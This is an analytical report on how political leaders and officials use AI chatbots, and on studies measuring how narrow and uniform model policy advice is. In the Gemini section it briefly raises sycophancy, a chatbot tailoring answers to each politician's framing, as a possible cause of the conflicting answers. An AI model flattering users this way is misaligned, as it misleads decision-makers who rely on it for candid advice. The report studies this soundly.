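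Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said that he tried an AI system on the "active pension", a tax break for people who work past retirement age, and found its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording". He ran it on his own computer to draft changes to the Income Tax Act, and it missed a recent amendment, according to *Merz Says He Is Testing AI for Government Work*, Particle.news' summary of a news agency report. His government had already decided on the policy, so the system could have affected details of the drafting but did not put the active pension on the agenda.

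Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, "I use AI. Yes, I do," but declined to say how when asked. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, notes that Trump's answer left it unclear whether he consults chatbots on policy.

### A president and his opponents ask the same chatbot

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, publicly shared a chatbot's answer during a political dispute. In October 2026 the head of a new agency that investigates serious crimes attended a cabinet meeting, and the opposition objected that the agency might one day have to investigate the people in the room. Lee then posted a message headed "I asked Gemini", as Yi reports in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026). According to the answer he shared from Google's chatbot, keeping the agency's head out would contradict the law that places the agency under the president. The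 answer also described the opposition's claim as sophistry, according to 凤凰网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese report based on the South Korean newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*.

Several opposition politicians also asked Gemini. Kim Jae-won asked whether the attendance could undermine confidence in the agency's neutrality, and was warned that it could create that impression. Yoon Sang-hyun said the answer he got was that regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won got a similar warning and accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". When *Chosun Ilbo* asked Gemini whether the arrangement was right, the answer was that heads of such agencies do not, in principle, attend.

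One supplier's AI therefore gave rival politicians opposite conclusions, which counts against the expectation that a shared adviser will make them agree. Sycophancy could explain the difference, but so could differences in what the two sides asked. Both sides could have received accurate answers, because the attendance may be legal and still damage public trust. In Yi's account, the answers don't include a third option, such as letting the agency's head attend only for budget matters, and neither side seems to have asked for one.

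Lee had been calling for such officials to attend since January, so Gemini did not give him the idea. His office said he had only checked facts about the law, and Lee said he already had the answer. He used the chatbot as ministers have long used consultants, to support a decision he had already made. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, supports naming one's sources so that others can check them, but she writes in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026) that this works less well for a chatbot, because the sources it lists may not be the ones that produced its answer.

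### Speeches

Reporters have found more AI in leaders' speeches than in their decisions, partly because anyone can examine a speech. The earliest well-known case was a demonstration in 2023. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, told parliament partway through a speech that ChatGPT had written what she had just read, RTÉ reported.

Schach (2026), in the *Die Zeit* investigation *Das komfortable Gefühl einer in sich stimmigen Erzählung*, found that AI had apparently written much of several speeches and articles by Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister. The newspaper ran 30 speeches through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Pangram rated 22 as human, seven as partly AI and one as almost entirely AI, according to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Міністр цифровізації Німеччини виступав з промовою, яку майже повністю згенерував ШІ* (2026).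 In one of the speeches with a high AI score, on 20 March 2026, Wildberger warned that children should not hand their thinking over to chatbots. He also told MPs in that speech that the government uses AI as well as talking about it (Wildberger, 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*).

Detection software makes mistakes, so a score for any single speech is weak evidence. The ministry provided stronger evidence when its spokesman told the news agency dpa that the minister "uses AI as a support tool" (Sarawak Tribune, 2026). The evidence about Mario Voigt, premier of the German state of Thuringia, is weaker. Gärtner writes in *Unendlich leer*, a newspaper column, that the transparency group FragDenStaat checked Voigt's speeches and texts, and that AI apparently produced some of them in full.

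A train passenger photographed an aide to British Prime Minister Andy Burnham apparently consulting ChatGPT before a speech in Cardiff in November 2026. The *Mail on Sunday*, which published the pictures, reported that the aide wanted ideas to make the speech more emotive. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026) quotes Downing Street's reply that the aide had asked for comments on a finished draft and that the speech used none of ChatGPT's suggestions. Both the photographs and the reply indicate that someone in Burnham's team consulted a chatbot, but Downing Street is the only source for the claim that this didn't affect the speech.

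Most speeches defend a policy the government has already chosen, so we can learn little from AI speechwriting about where the policy came from. Using AI may still affect the arguments that voters and other politicians hear for the policy.

### Legislators and their staff

The best evidence about legislatures comes from the Washington Post investigation, which drew on internal policies and interviews with more than two dozen members and staff of the US Congress. Both chambers have approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for official work, and the House has also approved Claude. In 2025 the House bought 6,000 Copilot licences, and roughly half are in use.

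Many of the reported uses are clerical or factual. Senator Elizabeth Warren looks up demographic information with ChatGPT. Representative Mike Flood, while working on a housing bill, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying family homes. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, on long drives across Alabama. He compares it to talking to an expert who may not be completely right but will "put you on the right path". Tuberville's use might influence his views more than Warren's influences hers, because a person who learns a subject from one source also picks up its emphasis on certain questions.

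One Republican aide writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot, and a subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. Hearings are one way Congress hears from people who disagree with it. If a chatbot mostly suggests prominent experts, it could narrow the human advice that members receive, and nobody in the room would be able to tell. But members and lobbyists also propose witnesses, and they have their own favourites.

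House guidance forbids staff to let AI finalise legislation. Most of the staff interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement. One former senior aide called his office's use of ChatGPT and Claude "a free-for-all".

State legislators often have less help, so they have more reason to rely on AI. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, uses it for policy research, speeches, letters to constituents and writing legislation. Of the American politicians in the investigation, she comes closest to depending on an AI adviser. The advice that AI replaces may not have been very varied. A 2019 investigation by *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity found that state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills over eight years that were copied almost entirely from model texts,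 many of which came from companies and interest groups. A chatbot could offer Hulse more approaches to a bill than a lobbyist, who usually brings one.

### The tariff formula

On 2 April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on nearly every country. Observers soon worked out that the rates came from a simple calculation. Others found that several chatbots suggested a similar one when asked how to set tariffs that would remove a trade deficit. Many people concluded that a chatbot had designed the policy.

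The US trade representative's office published the formula. If the United States imports goods worth $m$ from a country and exports goods worth $x$ to it, the tariff that would balance trade is

$$t = \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon \varphi m},$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly imports fall when their price rises, and $\varphi$ is the share of the tariff that reaches the import price. The office set $\varepsilon$ at 4 and $\varphi$ at 0.25. These multiply to 1 and disappear, which leaves the trade deficit divided by imports. For Vietnam in 2024, the deficit was about $123 billion and imports were about $137 billion, giving 90 per cent. The administration then roughly halved the result, so Vietnam's announced rate was 46 per cent, and it set a minimum of 10 per cent for everyone.

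A match between the policy and a chatbot's answer is good evidence that officials used the chatbot only if the policy would probably have looked different without it. Dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest way to turn a trade imbalance into a percentage, so officials could easily have thought of it themselves. Suppose that, before seeing the match, someone put the chance that officials took the formula from a chatbot at 10 per cent, and that officials working alone would have chosen such a formula half the time. The match should then raise the estimate only to about 18 per cent ($0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5)$). Also, many of the people who tested the chatbots already knew the formula and could word their questions to get it.

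The tariff formula may have come from elsewhere. *The Washington Post* reported that month that it resembled a method that Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, had published during Trump's first term. AlgorithmWatch concedes that the link between the formula and chatbots cannot be proved, and notes that the chatbots warned that the formula was extremely simplistic and risky. If officials did get the formula from a chatbot, they used it and ignored the warning, so they were at least partly responsible for narrowing the range of policy ideas.

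### An AI system in the cabinet

The United Arab Emirates has announced the most formal role for an AI adviser. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said a national AI system would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government-owned companies.

This shows that the government wants to appear to rely on AI, and perhaps that it intends to, but not which questions ministers put to the system or whether an answer ever changed a decision. The Albanian government designed its "AI minister", Diella, to handle public procurement rather than to advise on policy, so it is less relevant than its title suggests.

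### Who supplies the models

Most of the politicians in these cases use products from a few American companies. Kyle, Tuberville, Warren and Burnham's aide used ChatGPT, from OpenAI. Wildberger and Luna's staffer used Claude, from Anthropic, while Luna prefers Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Lee and his opponents all used Google's Gemini. Kristersson used LeChat, from the French company Mistral, the only one of these products made outside the United States.

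Official purchasing follows a similar pattern. Britain built its own assistant, Redbox. In the summer of 2025 it had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week, about five per user. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could get Microsoft's Copilot Chat at no extra cost. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Cabinet Office is replacing its services with Gemini and that the Ministry of Justice agreed to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT.

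Britain lost less variety in this change than it might seem, because Redbox was a "wrapper", a program that passes users' questions to someone else's language model. It used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Switzerland's GovGPT likewise uses Llama, from the American company Meta. Singapore's national SEA-LION programme has adapted models from Google, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba to South-East Asian languages. A government that builds its own tool gains control over its data and can add features such as a cabinet-note format, but the underlying model's training still shapes most of what the tool writes.

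The German federal government runs its own AI platform, KIPITZ, in state data centres and sends no data from it to outside AI companies. Rules for other chatbots vary by ministry. The finance ministry lets staff use public AI services only for public information and without logging in, while the housing ministry's rules cover only KIPITZ. These measures guard against leaks but don't make the advice more varied, since a model gives much the same answers wherever it runs. Switzerland has gone further toward independence with Apertus, a model that two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre trained from scratch and released openly in 2025.

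Counting products can overstate how many developers supply a government's AI. Suppose a legislature's staff send 40 per cent of their questions to Copilot, 30 per cent to ChatGPT, and 15 per cent each to Gemini and Claude. The effective number of products is 3.4. But if Copilot uses an OpenAI model, as it did for its first years, then 70 per cent of the questions go to one developer, and the effective number of developers is 1.9. These shares are invented because governments rarely publish how much their staff use each model.

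In the United States, AI companies have competed hard for federal business. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, announced deals that offered each agency ChatGPT and Claude for one dollar apiece and Gemini for 47 cents. xAI followed with Grok at 42 cents. At these prices an agency can afford several models, and the GSA also opened a shared platform where staff could try models from different companies. But the discounts were temporary, and an agency that has built its routines around one assistant may find it hard to switch when prices rise. Even before these deals, the generative AI uses reported by eleven agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

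The supply of AI models is less concentrated worldwide than among Western governments. Many Chinese local governments installed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. Officials in Beijing are therefore unlikely to use the same model as officials in Washington, who often share one with officials in London and Seoul.

### Who controls the answers

A government that buys a chatbot can also set conditions on its answers. Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology to exclude was diversity,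 equity and inclusion.

In guidance issued that December, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into contracts and to ask suppliers for a way to report bad answers and for documents such as a summary of the model's training, risks and limitations. These demands are fairly mild and could help users notice a slant in the model's answers. But a company might avoid contested subjects altogether to protect its contract. If it also changes its main model to satisfy the US government, instead of keeping a separate government version, it changes the advice that other countries get.

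Governments can also drop a supplier. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute went to court. A minister can dismiss a human adviser for similar reasons, but when a national government drops an AI supplier, every agency that used it loses the same source of advice.

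Microsoft tried to keep Congress's version of Copilot neutral by designing it to decline requests to criticise parties, politicians or political groups. This seems sensible for a tool that taxpayers fund and both parties use. But it means the tool can't fully serve as an advocate in Alexander George's multiple advocacy, since an advocate must sometimes argue that the other side has governed badly.

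On 29 September 2026, Trump launched a chatbot on America.gov, a website that helps the public find federal information and services. Asked that day about voter fraud in the 2020 election, it replied that official assessments had found none large enough to change the result, which contradicted Trump. The next day it answered the same question, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The chatbot still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever.

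America.gov serves citizens rather than leaders, but it shows how quickly one subject can disappear from a chatbot for every user at once. Its users could see that the chatbot refused to answer. If an operator removed rent control from the housing options a chatbot gave a minister, the minister would see no sign of the change.

### Frequent use, uncertain reliance

There is strong evidence that Western governments get their AI advice from only a few systems. That could change if more countries train their own models, but most of the national tools described here still depend on a handful of developers.

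Leaders and their staff clearly use chatbots often, but the evidence that they rely on them for important decisions is much weaker. Merz and Lee turned to chatbots after choosing a policy, and Burnham's aide already had a draft before using one. Wildberger and Hulse are the main exceptions, but neither has named a policy that came from a chatbot.

Leaders also have good reason to admit only to harmless uses. A prime minister loses little by saying she asks AI for second opinions, but she would look foolish if she said her pension reform came from ChatGPT. The lack of a proven case of heavy reliance is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. Heavy reliance seems most likely among people reporters rarely interview, such as junior officials who must send a minister policy options by the end of the day.

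## Tests of how many policy ideas the models offer

Officials may ask a chatbot which policy would work best. If chatbots keep naming the same few ideas, many ministries will receive much the same advice. Peter and colleagues ran the most direct test of this so far, on climate policy, and recorded which ideas models stop mentioning after post-training.

### The climate experiment

The researchers compared 29 models. Twenty-four came from eight families of open models, including Llama, Qwen and the Swiss Apertus. These were small base versions, post-trained versions of similar size, and larger post-trained versions. Four more were cheap, fast models from major developers (GPT-5-Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4), which the researchers call "leading". The last was ClimateGPT, which its developers trained to answer questions about climate.

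Each model had to describe in one sentence "the most promising concrete action to resolve the climate crisis", with the request worded in 64 ways by combining four adjectives, four nouns and four goals. Each model answered each wording 50 times, which produced 92,800 answers. Another model, GPT-5 mini, then picked out the key phrases. A program grouped a sample of 12,000 phrases into topics, and the researchers corrected the grouping by hand. A second program matched the rest to the most similar phrases in the sample. There were 48 topics in the end, such as nuclear power, carbon pricing and recycling. In a manual check, the automatic sorting was right nearly nine times in ten.

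To measure variety, they used an embedding, a program that turns a phrase into a list of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance $d$ between two phrases is 0 if they are identical and grows as their meanings diverge. For each model and wording, the researchers pooled all $K$ phrases from the 50 answers and averaged the distance over every possible pair:

$$\text{spread} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(w_i, w_j).$$

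Suppose the pool contains "solar power" three times and "land reform" once, and the distance between the two is 0.8. Three of the six pairs are identical and count as 0, and the other three count as 0.8, so the spread is 0.4. If each phrase appeared twice, four of the six pairs would differ, and the spread would be 0.53. The 50 answers resemble what 50 offices would get if they all asked the same question, so a low spread mainly indicates a narrow range of ideas across offices.

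Base models had the widest spread. Post-trained models of the same size had a narrower spread, and larger post-trained models had the narrowest. The leading models had a somewhat wider spread than the larger post-trained models, but no wider than the small post-trained ones.

To see which topics had gained or lost, the researchers estimated the chance $p$ that an answer would mention a given topic:

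$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{post}}\,x_{\text{post}} + \beta_{\text{large}}\,x_{\text{large}} + \gamma_{\text{family}} + \delta_{\text{wording}}.$$

Here $x_{\text{post}}$ is 1 for small post-trained models and 0 otherwise, $x_{\text{large}}$ is 1 for large post-trained models and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the starting level for base models. The last two terms give each model family and each wording its own tendency, so a family whose answers always mention forests doesn't distort the estimated effect of post-training.

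### What rose and what fell

Large post-trained models mentioned renewable energy much more often than base models, with a $\beta$ of 3.8. The paper describes this as making the topic about 44.7 times more likely to appear, since $e^{3.8} \approx 44.7$, but the formula multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, so the chance rises by a smaller factor. If base models mentioned renewable energy in 2 per cent of answers, the odds would be 2 to 98, or 0.0204. Multiplying by 44.7 gives odds of 0.91, which is a chance of about 48 per cent, or 24 times the starting rate. If the starting rate were 20 per cent, it would rise to 92 per cent, which is less than five times as high.

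Mentions of socio-political approaches and alternative economic systems fell, and models seldom raised either topic after post-training. The first topic covers phrases such as "collective action" and "systemic change". The second is less radical than its name suggests, since its most common phrases include "green finance" and "basic income".

Mentions of nuclear power also fell, with a $\beta$ of about −2, enough to take a topic from 10 per cent of answers to 1.5 per cent. Yet the leading models mentioned it much more often, and they promoted carbon pricing more than earlier models did. Post-training therefore doesn't push every idea in the same direction in every generation of models. A minister who asked the same question two years running could find nuclear power added to the list or dropped from it, without any new evidence about reactors.

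Overall, the models' proposals favour technology over changes in politics and the economy. Peter and colleagues point out that the geographer Karen O'Brien had already found a similar tendency in human discussion of climate change. The models may therefore be repeating a tendency that ministers' human advisers share. If so, replacing those advisers with models would narrow the range of policy ideas less than the comparison with base models suggests.

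The researchers repeated the test on poverty and homelessness with the eight base models and eight large post-trained ones. The average spread fell from 0.71 in the base models to 0.59 in the post-trained ones. This measure has no natural unit, so the fall does not mean a sixth of the ideas disappeared. Universal basic income ($\beta = 3.3$) and retraining for workers (2.4) appeared more often in the post-trained models' answers, while reform of landlords' powers (−3.1) and pension reform (−3.3) appeared less often. A coefficient of −3.1 means that an idea found in 10 per cent of base models' answers would appear in 0.5 per cent of post-trained models' answers.

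This second test weakens the case that post-training simply removes bold ideas, because a universal basic income would be a bigger change in most countries than new rules for landlords. But the wording of the prompts may have favored a basic income. One of the four goals they listed, to "guarantee sufficient income and reliable shelter for all", nearly describes one.

### Asking for more ideas

An official who finds a chatbot's first answer too obvious can ask for others. Peter and colleagues tried this with the four leading models. Each model listed 15 ideas, revised the list to make the ideas bolder and more different, and then answered the original question in one sentence. This made the most common topics slightly less dominant. Alternative economic systems recovered a little but stayed close to zero, and clean transport became rarer.

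The researchers scored only the final sentence, although an official would also read the lists. In the one conversation the paper prints, the first list includes heat pumps, methane leaks and carbon pricing, and the revised list includes a ban on diesel fleets and payments to farmers for storing carbon in soil. Either list would give a minister far more to consider than the final sentence, which leaves out carbon pricing. But neither list includes an alternative economic system, so even 15 ideas can leave out a whole school of thought.

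ClimateGPT's answers were the closest to those of the base models, though they still differed, especially on alternative economic systems. The researchers take this as support for using many specialised models instead of a few general ones, but a single model is weak evidence for that. ClimateGPT dates from 2024 and may have had less post-training than the big companies' models, so specialisation may not be the reason for its variety.

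Asking for several answers at once seems to produce more variety than repeating the same question. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked models to write about a famous member of a profession, such as a physicist. Ten separate requests produced only about two to four different valid names on average. Every model tested produced more when the researchers asked for several names in one request or kept asking for alternatives. But all the models together named only 2 to 24 per cent of the people on the matching Wikipedia lists, depending on the profession. Pressing for more names also produced mistakes, and 71 per cent of the names from one older model, Qwen 2.5, were invalid. An official who keeps asking for more options may similarly get policies that do not exist or would not work.

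Asking models for originality helps less. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write metaphors, using prompts that asked for surprising images or told the model to avoid what most models would write. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

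### Comparing one model with another

Officials in Beijing and Washington mostly use models from different companies, which adds variety to the advice they get only if the models answer differently. Jiang and colleagues tested how much models' answers differ by putting 100 open-ended questions from real users to 25 models and collecting 50 answers per question from each. They measured similarity with embeddings, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising" to describe a line of iPhone cases.

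These scores look extreme because the researchers compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which score 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question. Those pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. But two chatbots' housing plans could score 0.75 even if one proposed rent control and the other proposed factory-built homes.

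*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids this problem by asking for one word and counting exact matches. It covers 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so it is much more up to date than the climate experiment. Each model named one member of each of 96 categories, usually eight times. Oak made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95 per cent of the answers for tools. In 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable human answers, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

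When models did not give the most common answer, they usually gave the same second choice. For example, mustard made up 91 per cent of the condiments named other than ketchup. A minister who tells a chatbot to skip the obvious policy may therefore get the same second choice as her counterparts abroad. Agreement was much weaker in categories without an obvious example; honesty, the most common virtue named, made up only 23 per cent of answers. Some policy questions may also lack an obvious answer, and models may agree less on those.

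Models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. That comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and people choose them too. A greater worry is that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a second chatbot may become less useful as a check on the first.

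In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent ($0.75^{20}$). Some of those applicants were presumably too weak for any sensible employer to interview. But ministries that use different models to sift public consultation responses could similarly overlook the same submissions.

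### Chatbots and web search

Before chatbots, an official in a hurry would probably have searched the web. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared web search with 27 models on 155 topics, including democracy, nuclear weapons and events in the history of 12 countries. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests, such as a request for an essay, on each topic. A program split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The researchers then used the entropy version of the formula to calculate an effective number of claims.

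GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, while the top 40 Google results averaged at least 3,110, about 19 per cent more. The gap was much wider for most other models. Variety had grown over three years in most model families, and GPT-5 showed one of the largest gains between generations. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, as in the climate experiment.

Giving models search results raised the effective number of claims by roughly 70 per cent on average. The gain was greater for topics about the United States than for most other countries, probably because the researchers searched from there. The models' claims matched English Wikipedia better than local-language Wikipedia in five of the eight countries where the researchers could compare the two. The prompts were in English, so a government that asks in its own language might do better.

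This comparison is close to what an official might do, but it favors search, because few officials have time to read 40 web pages. Those who read only the top two could easily see fewer claims than a chatbot would give them. The researchers also counted claims without checking whether they were true, so some of the extra claims found on the web may be false.

Essays became more varied, while in the one-word census successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist and only the latest Claude models became less so. These results are compatible because a model can include more material in a long answer and still give the same answer when limited to one.

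### Why models converge

Most developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, and this seems to create shared preferences before post-training begins. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) used about a thousand examples to teach a base version of Llama to follow instructions. The examples included 30 metaphors, none of them about time or comparing anything to a river. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model compared it to a river in about half its answers. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich did not lead the model to use that comparison, but adding five to seven copies did. The researchers also found that base models converge on favourite answers when the prompt makes them write like an assistant.

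It is less clear how the training text produces the favourites. In Parikh's census, the favourite was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories. People write "potato" more often than "carrot", for example, but models chose carrot more often as the typical vegetable, and potato got only 4 of 828 answers. An idea's popularity in the training text therefore may not be enough to predict whether a chatbot will recommend it.

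Post-training then strengthens these preferences. The first stage, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, seems to matter most. Parikh and Fortier and colleagues both found that models had largely converged by the end of this stage, before any training on preferences between answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that one version of Olmo 3, which skipped this stage and learned only from rewards for its own answers, typically kept 94 per cent of the base model's variety. On creative writing it kept nearly all of it, but its texts won only about half of the quality comparisons, probably because its training had not rewarded good prose.

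Preferences may still add to the problem. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each answer in a set. The raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better, or thought them equally good. In these cases, the programs that developers use to score answers during training matched human ratings less well. If a scoring program gives one of two equally good answers a higher score, training will make the model more likely to give that answer. On a question such as rent control, that could turn an even split among the raters into a consistent recommendation.

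A third possible cause is that models learn from each other's output. Developers sometimes train a new model on an older model's answers, and chatbots' text also spreads across the web, where developers collect it. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the similarity between Chinese and American models, but they can't confirm it because the companies keep their training data secret. Sourati and colleagues cite experiments in which variety fell when models trained on other models' text. They also describe a loop in which people adopt the models' habits and the next models then train on what those people write. A ministry that publishes a chatbot's policy paper under its own name would add to this loop.

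### From test questions to policy advice

The climate experiment is good evidence that post-training changes which policies a model names first. It is weaker evidence about what leaders would lose, because the advice that chatbots displace comes from people, not base models. Some of a base model's variety is also probably noise. In one printed example, a base version of Qwen answers a question about surviving climate change by recommending that everyone eat plants. Limiting the analysis to relevant phrases removes nonsense, but not answers that a competent official would reject.

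Comparisons with people would be more useful, but the existing ones mostly concern creative writing. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that stories by ten models were more alike than stories by people. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that the best attempt to imitate a varied group of people with a language model reached 75 per cent of the variety of a human group. These results may not apply to policy, because finance ministries often copy each other, whereas novelists try to be different. A group of international pension advisers might well have scored lower than the models. A closer test for policy would compare the models' ideas with what people actually propose, for instance in public comments on a draft rule.

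The wording of the climate prompts also encouraged narrow answers. All 64 asked for one "concrete" proposal in a single sentence, usually with a word such as "best". This favours proposals such as a wind farm over a change in the economic system, which is hard to describe concretely in one sentence. The base models were given the same prompts, but post-trained models follow instructions more closely, so part of the measured narrowing may come from how closely they followed the wording. One post-trained model took "concrete" to mean the building material and recommended a reinforced concrete structure. Few officials would ask a question this way and use the first reply, although a minister working alone on her phone might.

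It is also uncertain how well the results apply to the models that governments use now. The researchers used cheap versions of the leading models because sampling the best ones thousands of times would have cost too much, and none of the models tested is more recent than early 2026. Full-size models could offer a narrower range of ideas, since larger models gave less varied answers in both the climate experiment and the comparison with web search, or a broader range, since newer models made more varied claims. The one-word census shows that models from the autumn of 2026 still strongly favour the same answers, but naming a tree is a very different task from planning an energy system. Repeating the climate test on current models would be fairly easy, as the original researchers spent less than £50 on outside computing services.

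The tests probably differ most from real use in leaving out the material an official would supply. None of the climate prompts came with documents or web pages. If Northland's official pastes in 30 pages by the ministry's economists, and Southland's official pastes in a report from the public-works department, the same chatbot should give them different options. Peter and colleagues accept that retrieved text might change which topics appear, but warn that a model's leanings can persist even when that text leans another way. How much AI advice differs between ministries may therefore depend on whether they still employ people who write different briefs.

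## Tests of which positions the models favour, and for whom

Before most US federal agencies can adopt a regulation, they must publish a draft, invite anyone to comment on it, and respond to the significant comments. These comments show what companies, unions, campaigners and individuals think of a real proposal, so they offer the comparison with people that the climate experiment lacked. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and tested how closely language models' feedback on the same drafts matched them.

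Some comments change the final regulation. The Department of Transportation proposed that airlines notify passengers when their wheelchairs had been loaded. One commenter suggested notifying them when a wheelchair had not been loaded. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers, before the cabin door closes, whether the wheelchair is on board and whether it was too big or heavy to fit. In a sample of 1,000 comments on provisions that agencies later changed or added, about 14 per cent supplied wording for the final rule.

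### Feedback on 558 draft regulations

In the DOCKETBench test, five models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and two versions of Llama) read the provisions of each draft and wrote the points that members of the public were likely to raise. For each of these points, a program found the most similar human points, and another model judged whether each match was the same, related, different or opposed. GPT-5 mini wrote about 47 points per draft, close to the human median of 48.

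Between 18 and 30 per cent of the models' points matched one that real people had made. The models reproduced 27 to 40 per cent of the points that people had made.

Even when the match is low, a model's feedback can give an official who also reads the comments more to consider, because more than half of the models' points were new points on subjects that commenters had raised. But some of the commenters' points would be lost if the feedback replaced the comments. The models' feedback was also spread evenly across 78 to 99 per cent of a draft's provisions, while people addressed 46 per cent and concentrated on a few. A minister who read only the models' feedback would find it hard to tell which provision was going to cause trouble.

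Spangher and colleagues also sorted GPT-5 mini's points and the human ones by what they asked the agency to do:

| Request | GPT-5 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Modify the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose it | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Support it | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Provide information | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Exempt someone | 1.1% | 2.7% |

The effective number of requests was 3.2 for people and 1.3 for the model. The model also gave a narrower range of reasons. Procedural objections, such as a complaint that a provision is unclear, made up 60 per cent of its points and 16 per cent of people's. Appeals to values made up 27 per cent of people's points and less than 5 per cent of the model's. Personal experience, the basis of 6 per cent of people's points, was almost absent from the model's.

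### Why a leader needs to hear outright opposition

Suppose Northland's housing minister wants every landlord to hold a licence, and asks a chatbot how people are likely to react. It suggests a lower fee for small landlords, a longer deadline and a clearer definition of "landlord". These may all be good ideas, but they are only useful if the scheme goes ahead. The reply leaves out the objection that the scheme will drive landlords out of the market, and the view of a tenants' union that wants rent control instead. It also doesn't mention that she could drop the scheme.

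Knowing what opponents want also helps a leader predict what will happen after the decision. A group that asks for a longer deadline will probably put up with a rule it dislikes, but one that wants no rule at all may go to court or campaign against the government at the next election. If a chatbot presents the second group's position as a request for changes, the leader will underestimate the resistance.

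The figures may exaggerate the problem. People who comment on a draft regulation are probably angrier about it than the general public, so 30 per cent is not a neutral benchmark. The researchers' instructions also asked for concrete points about particular provisions, which invites amendments. And a chatbot will usually give a minister the case against her scheme if she asks for it, though she has to think of asking.

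### Whose side the models took

To measure how much the models agreed with different kinds of commenters, Spangher and colleagues counted only cases where a model and a commenter had made the same point or opposite ones. A model that made the same point as unions four times and the opposite point six times would have 40 per cent agreement with unions.

GPT-4o mini showed 68 per cent agreement with public bodies that had commented, such as state agencies, and 38 per cent with labour unions. The larger Llama model's figures were 47 and 26 per cent. Four of the five models agreed least with unions, and the smaller Llama agreed least with expert organisations. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, which showed 68 per cent agreement with industry and 61 per cent with unions, so newer models may lean less towards particular groups.

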